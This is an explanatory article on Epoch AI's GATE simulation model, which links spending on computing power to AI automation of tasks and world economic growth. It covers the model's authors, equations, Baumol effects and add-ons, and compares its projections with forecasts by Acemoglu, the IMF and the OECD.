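# Andrei Potlogea and Epoch AI's GATE model of AI automation and economic growth

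## Andrei Potlogea, Epoch AI and the dispute over AI and growth

GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, is a simulation model of the world economy. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies where AI is heading, published it in March 2025. The model links spending on computing power to the share of human work that AI can do, and that share to economic output, part of which goes back into more computing power. The economist Andrei Potlogea is one of its nine authors. With Anson Ho, he also wrote the main public argument about what the model shows.

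GATE is an integrated assessment model, which joins a technical process and an economy so that each affects the other. The best-known examples come from climate economics, where output causes emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming cuts output. GATE models the development of AI instead of the climate. Anyone can change its assumptions in an online version. The results depend on those assumptions, and Epoch AI warns in its documentation that the results are not its own forecasts.

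### Who built GATE

Potlogea is a lecturer in economics at the University of Edinburgh, according to his university profile and the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a European network of economists through which he also publishes. His other published research is on different subjects. A 2023 discussion paper with Diego Battiston, Stephan Maurer and José V. Rodríguez Mora examines the "Great Gatsby Curve", the tendency for high inequality to go with low mobility between generations, and how that relationship changes over time. RePEc, an index of economics papers, lists further versions of the paper up to 2026, along with earlier work by Potlogea and Maurer on how oil affected women's jobs and marriages.

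GATE's core contributors were Potlogea, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu, Anson Ho, Jaime Sevilla and Matthew Barnett. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), has three other authors, Edu Roldán, Matej Vrzala and Robert Sandler, and describes each person's role in an appendix. Erdil started the project, developed the early prototype and had a central part in the theory. Potlogea "contributed significantly to the technical exposition and introduced refinements to the economic model". Besiroglu coordinated the work, Ho helped to set the parameter values and gathered outside feedback, and Sevilla and Barnett contributed to the writing. Roldán led the engineering, and Vrzala and Sandler worked on the interactive version.

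Three of the nine have since left Epoch for Mechanize, a startup that builds simulated workplaces in which AI systems can learn to do people's jobs. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced it in *Mechanize, Inc* on 17 April 2025, less than four weeks after GATE came out, and gave its goal as "the full automation of the economy". Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Barnett had already left Epoch and that Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay about another month. The founders put the market at around $60 trillion a year, their figure for all the wages in the world, and expected fully automating labour to produce explosive growth.

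A reader may fairly wonder whether people with that ambition built a model that favors their views. Readers can at least inspect the parameters, and Potlogea was not among the founders. Sevilla is now Epoch's chief executive and Ho a senior researcher, according to Epoch AI's profiles of them. Roldán and Sandler appear on Epoch AI's team page, but Potlogea and Vrzala do not. Potlogea seems to be an outside collaborator who, besides working on GATE, co-hosted with Ho a conversation with the economist Luis Garicano for Epoch AI's podcast.

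### Two per cent in a decade or thirty per cent a year

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) introduce the dispute by describing its two extremes. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in 2024, expects AI to add less than 2% to US GDP over ten years. Others think AI could push annual growth in gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, above 30%. The literature calls growth at that pace "explosive growth". The recent average is about 3%, the figure Epoch AI gave when it launched *GATE* (2025).

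An economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. At 30% it doubles in under three years and is almost fourteen times as large after ten. The two claims are far apart under any conversion, although they are in slightly different units. Acemoglu's number is an addition to whatever the United States would have produced anyway, while the other is a total growth rate for the world.

Acemoglu used a simple calculation to estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by 0.66% over ten years. TFP is the output that the amounts of labour and capital in use do not explain, and economists usually read it as the level of technology. Acemoglu started with the share of work that AI could affect, roughly a fifth. He kept only the part that would be profitable to hand over to AI, about a quarter of that fifth, because in the other cases the cost of using AI may exceed the benefit,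 as MIT Sloan explains. That left 4.6% of tasks. In Fortune (2024), he multiplied this share by an average productivity gain of about 14% to get the 0.66% rise.

The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* splits the 14% into a cost saving of 27% and labour's share of the value that the tasks add. It also lists his inputs alongside those of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, two economists who used the same formula in the same year.

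| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of value added | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The results differ by a factor of ten even though they rest on the same theory. Aghion and Bunel choose a higher number at every step, so no single input accounts for the gap.

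Acemoglu's estimate has changed little since. In June 2026 he put the TFP gain at roughly 0.55% over the coming decade, with about 5% of tasks profitably automated and GDP 1% or 1.5% higher, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. GDP can rise by more than TFP because firms that become more productive also tend to invest more. The Stone Center's page, updated in November 2026, still gives the 0.66% figure.

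It is odd that Acemoglu's forecast has stayed the same while AI has changed so much. Its cost savings come from studies of AI tools in real workplaces, which can only measure the tools available at the time. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* notes that the calculation also excludes the use of AI to predict the shapes of proteins, an important scientific use. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on American productivity growth appears small so far and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. These findings fit Acemoglu's forecast, but they would also fit the early years of a much steeper growth path, so they don't show which is right.

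The high forecasts come mostly from people who build AI or are close to those who do. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects several. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of growth of 10 to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, wrote of 30% or more. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and an investor in Mechanize, advises people to expect doublings of the economy in the 2030s.

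The economists Moll and Imas describe themselves as very optimistic about what AI will be able to do, but they still consider growth of 4 to 5% a year a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Even that would be a large change, since an economy growing at 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, covers nearly the whole range in one model. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year, which is still only half the rate that counts as explosive.

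### Why labour that money can buy changes growth

The case for very fast growth rests on a difference between workers and machines. An economy produces things with labour and capital (buildings, equipment, computers and so on). Investment can add capital but can do little to increase the number of workers, which depends on births, migration and the roughly twenty years it takes to bring someone up.

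This is why investment alone brings diminishing returns. In a common textbook formula, output rises with the capital stock raised to a power below one, which GATE sets to 0.35 by default. If a country doubles its machines but keeps the same workforce, output rises by about 27%. Doubling the machines again adds another 27% but costs twice as much. Each worker has more machines to look after, so each extra machine adds less. If the workforce doubled along with the machines, output would double too.

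AI labour does not have this limit, or not in the same way. A firm that wants another thousand AI workers can buy chips and run more copies of the software. Potlogea and Ho think the one lesson to draw from the literature on explosive growth is that AI labour is far more "accumulable" than human labour. More output pays for more chips, which do more work and add to output, without waiting for a new generation to grow up. Meanwhile, chips improve and algorithms get more out of each one, so the same money buys more labour each year. The argument does require this labour to be cheap relative to what it produces, because adding AI workers that cost more to run than they earn would not help growth.

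Research is another route to faster growth. Technology improves largely because people work on improving it, and the work seems to get harder as the easy discoveries are used up. Theories built on these two observations are called semi-endogenous growth theories. Economists call the growing difficulty "fishing out". In the *GATE* paper's example for computer hardware, with the difficulty parameter set to 0.5, each doubling of chip efficiency slows further progress by a factor of √2, or about 30%, for the same research effort. A society therefore needs more and more researchers to keep technology improving at a steady rate. Population growth eventually sets the pace as long as researchers are human, but investment sets it if AI systems can do the research.

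Potlogea and Ho point to earlier work by Erdil and Besiroglu in which research matters a great deal for growth. A good idea can serve the whole economy at once, so doubling labour and capital, and with them research, may more than double output. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets bigger. They add that explosive growth does not require such increasing returns. If AI labour multiplies fast enough, an economy in which doubling the inputs only doubles output could still grow by more than 30% a year. GATE models progress in AI hardware and algorithms but not in other technologies.

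The sceptics mostly accept this reasoning. Moll and Imas write that nothing in standard growth theory limits growth to single digits, and that an enhanced version of a model they teach to undergraduates will produce explosive growth from ordinary-looking numbers. But they doubt that all the conditions for it will hold in practice.

### The Baumol effect

The best-known reason for doubt is named after the economist William Baumol, who observed in the 1960s that a string quartet needs as many musicians as it ever did. Manufacturing had become many times more productive and live music had not, so concerts grew expensive compared with manufactured goods. Similarly, when only some tasks in a production process become much faster, the slow ones can come to take up most of the time and money and limit total output. If AI could design a new drug in an afternoon, the clinical trials would still take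 years, and the number of new drugs reaching patients would depend mostly on the trials.

How much the remaining tasks hold back output depends on how far more of one task can make up for less of another. GATE represents this with a substitution parameter, which is always below zero. The lower it is, the more the remaining tasks limit output. In the paper's example, the parameter is −0.5 and labour is spread evenly over all tasks. If a third of the tasks then receive unlimited labour, total output rises to only 2.25 times its original level, because the other two thirds are unchanged and ⅔ raised to the power of 1/(−0.5), or −2, is 9/4. At −5, the lowest value in the paper's range, the same change would raise output by about 8%.

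The formula's limit on output depends on the share of tasks automated. With the parameter still at −0.5, output quadruples if half of all tasks become limitless and increases a hundredfold if nine tenths do. As the share approaches all tasks, the limit grows without bound. Acemoglu expects AI to take over only 5% of tasks profitably. At that share, output could rise by no more than about 11% even if AI did those tasks infinitely well, and he assumes a far smaller gain on each task. His forecast is low chiefly because he thinks AI will do few tasks, and do them only somewhat more cheaply.

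On this point he is closer to the other side than you would expect from the headline numbers. He told Lichtenberg that very large productivity gains from automation would need "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. He doubts that it is near, because he thinks current models still fail at too much of what real jobs involve. Someone who expects AI to take over most tasks within a decade or two can accept nearly all of his economics and still reach a very different estimate.

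## How GATE turns spending on computing into automated work and output

In GATE, the share of tasks that AI will do depends on how much computing power the world has paid for, whereas Acemoglu's calculation takes that share as a fixed input. A simulation begins in 2025 with a gross world product of $110 trillion and 3.6 billion workers, and moves forward one year at a time. The *GATE* paper divides the feedback loop between computing and output into three modules: AI development, automation and the wider economy.

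### From money to computing power

GATE counts computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a computer. Spending can increase the supply in three ways: buying chips, funding research that makes new chips better, and funding research that makes AI software more efficient. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. If a better algorithm reaches the same result with half the operations, each physical operation counts as two effective ones.

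Software efficiency starts at 1. Hardware efficiency starts at 10^18 FLOP a year per dollar, roughly what Nvidia's H100 chip delivers at a price of $40,000. Research then improves both by the same rule:

growth rate of efficiency = θ × (current efficiency)^−φ × (research spending)^λ × (share of the distance to the ceiling that remains)

Epoch AI sets the constant θ so that first-year progress matches recent trends, which it puts at 27.5% a year for hardware and 70% for software. The exponent λ is 0.14 for both, so doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only about 10%. Epoch AI started from an estimate of 0.4 for human work on the chess program Stockfish, which had by far the best data. It then multiplied this by 0.35 because extra money partly goes into higher prices, so research grows less than proportionally.

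The exponent φ sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and the sources conflict on its value for software. Epoch AI's documentation gives the ratio λ/φ as 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software. With λ at 0.14, the software ratio implies a φ of about 0.11, so each doubling of efficiency would slow further progress by 7 or 8%. The paper divides the original 0.4 by 1.25 to get a software φ of 0.32, which would slow progress by about 20% per doubling. It is unclear which value the simulation uses. The difference could matter, because Epoch AI lists the returns to research among the settings that most affect the results.

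The last factor in the rule equals 1 at the start and falls toward 0 as efficiency approaches its maximum, with the distance measured on a logarithmic scale. For hardware, the maximum is 10^23 FLOP a year per dollar, 100,000 times the starting level, based on how little energy chips of today's type could ever use. Once chips provide about 300 times as much computation per dollar as in 2025, they are halfway to the maximum on this scale, and the factor halves the pace of progress.

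The software ceiling, 10,000 times the 2025 level, is closer to a guess. A theoretical minimum for image recognition suggests that software could improve by ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and a comparison with the human brain suggests twelve. A third argument is that software improved by about four orders of magnitude in the decade after 2014 and could plausibly do so again. GATE uses this last figure, which is by far the most cautious.

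Buying chips quickly is expensive because factories and specialised machines take years to build. If x is the amount of new computing bought in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, GATE's default settings give:

total cost = cost at normal prices × ((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) ÷ 8x

Adding a tenth to the computing stock costs about a third more than the normal price, adding half costs almost four times the normal price, and doubling it costs ten times. The 2 in the formula is a timescale in years, in line with the 1.6 to 2.2 years it takes to build a chip factory. The exponent of 4 has less support, since Epoch AI simply chose a higher value than the 2 it uses for ordinary capital.

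The computing stock also loses 30% of its capacity each year, compared with 6.5% for other capital. The 30% figure comes from the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, whose graphics chips lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. Under the cost formula, replacing these losses alone costs about 2.3 times the normal price. Heat also limits usable computing to 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, which is what the best possible chips could do with 1% of the energy that Earth receives from the Sun. The simulation starts with about 10^28 FLOP a year for running AI, so this limit has almost no effect for a long time.

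A new algorithm can run on every chip already installed, so doubling software efficiency immediately doubles the world's effective compute. A new chip design only increases the computing per dollar of future purchases. In GATE's equation, the stock of effective compute grows at the rate of software progress, shrinks by 30% a year, and gains whatever new chips provide at current hardware and software efficiency. This creates a reason to delay buying chips until hardware improves, but no reason to wait for better software. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, considered this distinction between hardware and software central to how investment behaves and knew of no earlier economic model that included it.

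### From computing power to automated tasks

Effective compute can go to training AI or to running it (inference). GATE treats training as a single run that never ends and gets bigger every year. The run starts at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, an estimate of the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra. Real companies train many separate models, but training compute grows so fast that the most recent years account for most of the total anyway.

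The share of tasks that AI can do begins at 10% and stays there until compute passes a threshold. It then rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

share = 10% + 90% × (log of compute − log of threshold) ÷ (log of compute for full automation − log of threshold)

In GATE, full automation requires 10^36.5 FLOP. This figure comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The report estimated the computation needed to train transformative AI, partly by analogy with the human brain and evolution. The figure is highly uncertain, and the range in the GATE paper is 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP.

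The "FLOP gap" is the distance between the compute at which automation begins and the compute required for full automation. GATE sets it at 55% of the logarithmic distance between the largest training run at the start of 2025 and full automation. That full distance is about 10.8 orders of magnitude, so automation begins near 10^30.5 FLOP. From there, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 percentage points to the share of tasks that can be automated. Epoch AI chose 55% because compute should reach this threshold after about a decade of growth at recent rates, and other researchers expected considerable automation within that time. Epoch AI describes the evidence for this choice as weak, but the gap and the compute requirement for full automation are among the settings that most affect the model's results.

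Epoch AI set the starting figure of 10% by working backwards from the share of world output that goes to computing, so that running AI would have some value from the first year. The figure isn't a count of jobs that AI does today. Epoch AI also cites work by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found a net change of about 10% in the task content of production between 1987 and 2017.

Training is a one-off cost, because anyone who has a finished model can copy it, while inference costs money with every use. The two can partly replace each other. A chess program plays better if it searches more moves, and a language model can solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or picks the best of many attempts. GATE represents this as:

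effective size of a model = training compute × (inference multiplier)^(1/m)

The default for m is 2. In the paper's example, a model trained with 10^30 FLOP and given 100 times the usual inference compute counts as a model trained with 10^31 FLOP, because the square root of 100 is 10. The multiplier can go as high as 100,000, which makes a model count as about 316 times its real size. At that maximum, reaching the threshold takes a training run of only about 10^28 FLOP, a little over 200 times the starting point, and full automation takes about 10^34 FLOP. Both are much lower than the headline numbers.

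Being able to do a task is only half of automation, since someone also has to pay to run the AI. GATE measures the resulting labour in digital workers:

digital workers on a task = inference compute given to the task ÷ compute needed to match one human worker

Running one digital worker takes from 10^15 FLOP a year on the easiest task to 10^24 on the hardest. The low figure comes from early software for recognising handwritten characters. The high one comes from Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, which Epoch AI raised by a factor of 10 to 100 because brains are very efficient. The 10^28 FLOP a year available at the start could run ten trillion digital workers on the easiest task but only 10,000 on the hardest, if AI could do that task at all.

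These are minimum requirements. If a task requires a larger training run than any done so far, the inference compute it needs rises with the square of the ratio between the required run and the largest one. With a largest run of 10^30 FLOP, a task that requires 10^31 needs a hundred times its minimum inference compute, and AI can't do a task that requires more than about 316 times the largest run. Larger training runs therefore let AI do more tasks and reduce the inference compute needed for the harder ones it can already do. GATE assumes that a larger model never needs more inference compute for the same task, and Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, asked for a clearer justification of this assumption. Training stops in GATE once AI can do every task, because it has no further use.

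### From digital workers to output

Digital workers count exactly the same as people. On a task that AI can do, labour is the number of people plus the number of digital workers. On any other task, it is the number of people. As Epoch AI acknowledged when it launched *GATE*, this means that AI can replace human labour in every task without needing robots or other equipment. GATE then combines all the tasks into one total:

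total labour = (average across tasks of labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If the substitution parameter ρ were 1, this would be an ordinary average. A negative ρ gives more weight to the tasks with the least labour, which is how the Baumol effect enters the model. At the default of −0.65, if half the tasks have 100 units of labour and half have 1, the total is about 2.7, compared with an ordinary average of 50.5.

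The value of −0.65 for ρ comes from a statistical review by Michael Knoblach and two colleagues, who put the long-run elasticity of substitution between 0.45 and 0.87. This elasticity measures how readily producers switch between inputs when relative prices change, and ρ equals the elasticity minus one, divided by the elasticity. The range for ρ is therefore −1.22 to −0.15, with a midpoint of −0.69, which the paper gives as about −0.65. The rounding hardly matters, but the review covers substitution between capital and labour in the United States. In GATE, ρ describes how well one kind of work can make up for another, which may be quite different. The paper lists ρ among the parameters with very limited evidence.

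Labour and capital then produce output through a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in growth economics:

output = A × (total labour)^0.65 × (capital)^0.35

With these exponents, doubling labour alone raises output by 57%. Users can add a third input in fixed supply, such as land, but its exponent is zero by default. Ordinary capital starts at $450 trillion and also becomes more expensive to expand quickly, though less steeply than computing. If the world invested an amount equal to the whole capital stock in one year, the formula implies that about 73% of the money would become new capital and 27% would be lost. Epoch AI's documentation says instead that about 70% would be lost.

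A is total factor productivity, which GATE holds constant because it leaves out progress in technologies other than AI. Epoch AI left this progress out partly because including it would often make growth accelerate without limit, and the planner would then be comparing infinite amounts of consumption. Epoch AI thinks the omission may make the growth results too low.

### The social planner and how GATE finds a solution

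GATE uses a social planner, an imagined single decision-maker who allocates resources to maximise people's welfare over time, instead of modelling companies, investors and governments separately. Each year the planner splits output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and splits effective compute between training and inference. The shares in each group must add up to one, so the planner has five free choices a year.

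Welfare depends on consumption per person. The planner discounts future welfare by 5% a year, partly offset by population growth of 0.25%. An extra dollar also adds less welfare when people are richer. With the default setting of 1.45 for η (relative risk aversion), doubling a person's consumption divides the value of the next dollar by about 2.7. Both assumptions discourage investment, because its benefits come later, when people are richer.

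The planner may be less artificial than it sounds. In a review for Epoch AI, Golub points out that markets would reach the same allocation if they were sufficiently complete, meaning roughly that people could trade everything of value, including claims on the future. The exception is research that benefits others who don't pay for it. By default, though, the planner knows exactly how automation will unfold, which no real investor does.

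No formula gives the planner's best plan, so GATE searches for it by gradient descent, the basic method developers use to train neural networks. The program starts with a guess for every yearly choice and calculates the resulting welfare. It then adjusts each choice slightly to raise welfare, and repeats this until further changes barely help. The search typically covers 160 years, which means adjusting 800 choices at once, but the results cover only the first 80 years. Without the extra years, the planner would have less and less reason to invest towards the end of the reported period. The program calculates the remaining choices, such as how to spread inference across tasks, directly from formulas.

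A search like this can get stuck on a plan that no small change improves, even though a very different plan would be better. The online version runs two checks for errors, including one that compares the result with a deliberately simpler plan. The published paper still contains a drafting note about explaining how the program avoids getting stuck. Epoch AI advises anyone who gets a strange result to change the settings slightly and see whether the result changes a lot.

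The paper's parameter tables and the text that explains them also disagree in several places. The values in Epoch AI's documentation are the ones to use:

| Setting | Paper's table | Paper's text | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software ceiling (multiple of 2025 level) | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| FLOP gap, as a share of the distance to full automation | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| λ for software research | 0.0625 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
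| Initial yearly spending on software research | $5 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |

### The three add-ons

The default planner accounts for the full benefits of research, knows how far automation will go, and can move people between tasks at no cost. Each of GATE's three add-ons removes one of these advantages.

The R&D wedge represents the fact that a company doing research captures only part of the research's value. When the planner estimates what research spending will achieve, it divides the spending by the wedge, and so it spends less on research. The wedge is 8 by default, and Potlogea and Ho use 10. The planner plans the whole simulation using these underestimated returns and never revises the plan, but the program calculates what happens using the true returns.

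Dividing research spending by a wedge of 10 lowers the progress that the planner expects from a given budget by only about 28%, because spending enters the growth rule with an exponent of 0.14. The paper's formula for the return on an extra dollar of research seems to omit a further division by the wedge. Taken literally, the formula would make research look more attractive. The documentation also describes a harsher version in which the wedge lowers the true returns as well as the expected ones.

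With investor uncertainty switched on, the planner considers several possible paths for automation. All of them follow the same line at first, but some stop rising before they reach 100%. The planner gives each path a probability and chooses the plan with the highest expected welfare. When automation passes the point where a path would have stopped, the planner rules that path out. The simulation always follows the path that goes furthest, so investors can only be surprised by AI automating more than they expected.

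Epoch AI's documentation gives an example in which the planner starts with a 50% chance that automation stops at half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it stops at 80%, and a 20% chance that it reaches 100%. Once automation passes half of all tasks, the documentation splits the first path's 50% evenly between the other two, giving them 55% and 45%. The paper's formula instead scales up their probabilities in proportion, as standard probability theory requires, giving 60% and 40%. The discrepancy doesn't affect Potlogea and Ho's setting, an even chance that automation stops at 30% or reaches 100%, because only one path remains after the first is ruled out.

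The last add-on prevents people from changing tasks. By default, workers move freely out of automated tasks and spread evenly over the ones that AI can't yet do. With the add-on, every task keeps its original workforce, which grows only with the population. When AI can do half of all tasks, each remaining task has twice as many workers by default, but no extra workers with the add-on. Epoch AI considers neither case realistic and includes these extremes to test how much the movement of workers matters.

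## What GATE projects and what Potlogea concludes from it

On its default settings, GATE projects that world economic growth will speed up almost at once, reaching 23% a year in 2027, the third year of the simulation. In a June 2025 essay, Potlogea and Ho report that growth may already exceed 20% a year by the time AI can do about 30% of all tasks. Explosive growth comes later and requires AI that can do something like 50 to 70% of tasks. They had expected the model to produce explosive growth at some point, but were surprised that growth took off so long before full automation.

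The planner puts about $25 trillion into AI in 2025, which Potlogea and Ho give as 24% of gross world product. At the launch of *GATE* three months earlier, Epoch AI gave a figure of 20%, or nearly $20 trillion, and called it unrealistic. Because bringing automation forward is worth so much, the planner spends this money well before AI produces much, and takes a good part of it from ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. Epoch AI also reported that even modest returns to research gave the world enough computing to automate most tasks within two decades. While that happens, growth runs at 2 to 20 times its usual 3%, or 6% to 60% a year.

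GATE's projections are least reliable for the period after full automation, which Epoch AI warns the model probably predicts poorly. Models of this kind often predict that growth then levels off at a high rate, according to the *GATE* paper. But GATE leaves out new technologies outside AI, which could keep growth rising.

### Why 30% of tasks goes such a long way

GATE's production equations show where the early growth comes from. The following example is an illustration and not a run of the model. Suppose that workers start out spread evenly over all tasks, that capital stays fixed, and that a share f of the tasks suddenly gets unlimited AI labour. Output can then rise at most by these factors:

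if workers cannot change tasks: (1 − f)^(0.65/ρ)

if workers can change tasks: (1 − f)^(0.65/ρ − 0.65)

If f is 30% and the substitution parameter ρ is at its default of −0.65, the tasks with unlimited labour drop out of the sum, because a huge number raised to a negative power is close to zero. The other 70% then fix total labour at 0.7^(1/−0.65), or 1.73 times its old level. Labour enters output with an exponent of 0.65, so output rises to 1.43 times its old level. If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has 1.43 times as many workers as before, and output rises to 1.80 times its old level.

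| ρ | Can workers change tasks? | Largest rise in output | Yearly growth if spread over 3 years | Yearly growth if spread over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.65 | Yes | 1.80 times | 22% | 6% |
| −0.65 | No | 1.43 times | 13% | 4% |
| −5 | Yes | 1.32 times | 10% | 3% |
| −5 | No | 1.05 times | 2% | 0.5% |

The production equations limit how much the economy gains from automating 30% of tasks, but the growth rate depends on how fast the automation comes. The same 1.80-fold rise can mean very fast growth or a decade of strong growth. In GATE, the speed of automation depends on computing power, which in turn depends on investment. Raising the share of automated tasks from 10% to 30% requires about 20 times as much effective compute. A planner who spends a quarter of world output on AI will reach 30% much sooner than one who spends 1%.

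The table makes GATE look slightly better than it should, because a simulation starts with 10% of tasks already automated and plenty of digital workers to do those tasks. Going from 10% to 30% raises output 1.51 times, or 15% a year over three years, if workers can move. Growth above 20% in the default run requires faster automation than that, more capital, or both.

Each further step of automation also adds more output than the one before, because fewer tasks remain to limit output and more people are available to do each of them. With the default ρ and workers who can move between tasks, going from 30% to 40% of tasks automated raises output by up to 29%, and going from 60% to 70% raises it by up to 61%. This helps explain why growth in GATE keeps accelerating and passes 30% a year somewhere in the second half of the automation process.

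### How much the add-ons slow it down

Potlogea and Ho consider 23% growth in 2027 "extremely unlikely". They describe the three add-ons as an attempt to tame the model. With all three switched on, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their twentieth-century peaks. Growth still becomes explosive, but only around full automation.

This is a large reduction, but the test is perhaps less demanding than it sounds. Investors start out fearing that automation will stop at 30% of tasks. The 12% figure is measured at 40%, when they are already certain that full automation is possible. The only remaining effect of their earlier caution is that they have less computing than they would otherwise have. Both runs also assume that full automation will come. Someone who thinks AI will get stuck at 30% disagrees with that assumption and, in the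 illustration above, would expect output to rise by up to 80% and then return to ordinary growth.

Potlogea and Ho also write that much stronger Baumol effects typically don't prevent large accelerations in growth. Their footnote cites the GATE paper's appendix on the choice of ρ, which contains a worked example but no simulations at lower values. The equations support this claim only in part. With ρ at −5, the lowest value in the paper's range, automating 30% of tasks within three years could still give growth of 10% a year, as long as workers can move to the tasks that AI can't do. If they can't, even unlimited AI labour on 90% of tasks would raise output by only 35% in total. The *GATE* paper describes the effects of this movement on the path of output as typically modest. That may be true of the default settings, but it seems wrong for an economy with strong Baumol effects, where nearly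 all the early gain comes from workers moving.

### The $25 trillion puzzle

Actual investment in AI in 2025 was far below the $25 trillion that GATE's planner chooses. Epoch AI's starting figure for yearly spending on AI computing is $200 billion, less than a hundredth of that amount. The $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners promised for Stargate, their data centre project, would cover about a week of the planner's spending.

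Potlogea and Ho explain the planner's choice by how much full automation would be worth. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI capture much of that. Spending an enormous sum now can therefore be worthwhile if it brings full automation closer. Discounting only partly weakens this argument. At 5% a year, $50 trillion received twenty years from now is worth about $19 trillion today, and AI labour would go on producing value every year after that.

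The planner also pays heavily to expand computing quickly. Under GATE's cost formula, spending a hundred times what it takes to double the computing stock in a year would add only about four times as much computing. Much of the $25 trillion therefore probably pays for speed, and a planner willing to pay this must place an extremely high value on getting automation early.

To explain why real investors behave so differently from what GATE projects, Potlogea and Ho first consider the reason behind the R&D wedge, but switching the wedge on barely changes investment in 2025. Adding investor uncertainty has a larger effect. Together, the two add-ons cut initial investment from 24% of GWP to around 15%, which is still over $16 trillion.

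Potlogea and Ho also offer several explanations for the gap that GATE doesn't include. Investors may expect regulation to block the use of AI, or governments to tax away unusually high profits. Nobody knows what it will cost to automate physical work that needs robots. Investors may also dislike odds they can't estimate, assume that the future will resemble the past, or follow one another. GATE may also be wrong in ways that investors can see. Potlogea and Ho can't tell which of these matters most, but they think the gap should move people at least somewhat towards the view that the world invests too little in AI. They add that any case for investing more has to be weighed against the harm that AI development may do to others.

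This is the weakest part of their argument. The hundredfold gap between the investment GATE recommends and the actual level could mean that investors are making a huge mistake or that the model is wrong. The wider the gap, the more likely it looks that the model is wrong, particularly since Epoch AI has itself blamed unrealistic results on the assumption that AI needs no robots. A much smaller increase in investment could still be justified, but GATE's figure is little help in deciding how large it should be.

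### The case for moderate confidence

Potlogea and Ho make a better case on growth, and it doesn't depend on the number for 2027. They took a standard macroeconomic model, added the main features of AI development, and set the parameters from the available evidence and expert opinion. More often than not, the model produced a large acceleration in growth. When they added frictions that sceptics had named, the acceleration was smaller but still occurred. They left these frictions off by default because sceptics can always propose another bottleneck, and at some point adding more until growth looks normal means choosing the answer in advance.

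On this view, the Baumol effect is real but limits growth less than many economists assume. So anyone who is sure that explosive growth can't happen can't rely on the Baumol effect alone, and needs a reason to think that AI will stop well short of automating most tasks, that it will spread very slowly, or that some limit outside the model will constrain growth. The illustration supports this for the default ρ, but for much lower values only when people can change jobs.

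Potlogea and Ho recommend a "third way" between the two camps, which is to be optimistic about AI's effect on growth with moderate confidence. They don't conclude that explosive growth is coming. GATE's results depend on uncertain parameters, and they expect all existing models, including their own, to get important things wrong. For example, they consider it overconfident to assign a probability below 1% or above 99% to growth above 30% a year being possible by the end of the century.

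Those limits are wide enough to include both someone who puts the chance at 3% and someone who puts it at 95%, though the two would want very different policies. Acemoglu's estimate also covers only ten years, so he could be right about that decade and still give explosive growth a fair chance by 2100. The essay makes a good case against certainty, but it does little to settle the argument about the next ten years, where most of the public disagreement lies.

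Potlogea and Ho insist that their conclusions are qualitative, namely that accelerations come more easily than they had thought and that much higher investment could pay off. Epoch AI likewise describes the model's quantitative predictions as "substantially more uncertain and unreliable" than its general patterns. That is a sensible way to read GATE, but the qualitative conclusions are hard to separate from the numbers in practice. Much of the essay's case depends on growth taking off when a low share of tasks is automated, such as 30% rather than 95%.

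### The world economy in 2025, 2026 and 2027

Growth so far looks ordinary. The International Monetary Fund's October *World Economic Outlook* (2026) put world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and projected 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, as Hou (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In its 4 December update, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, forecast 3.2% for 2026 and 3.3% for both 2027 and 2028, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). GATE's default figure for 2027 is about seven times either forecast for that year.

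| | GATE, default run | Actual or official forecast |
|---|---|---|
| World growth in 2027 | 23% | 3.3% (OECD), 3.4% (IMF) |
| AI investment | 24% of GWP in 2025 | 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026 |

The investment figure comes from Epoch AI's research page *Economic impact of AI*. Spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking made up 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom. Many of the companies doing the spending are based in the United States, so the world share is probably lower. Even if every country invested at the American rate, the world share would be about a seventeenth of the share that GATE's planner chooses, and about a tenth of the share it chooses with the R&D wedge and uncertainty switched on.

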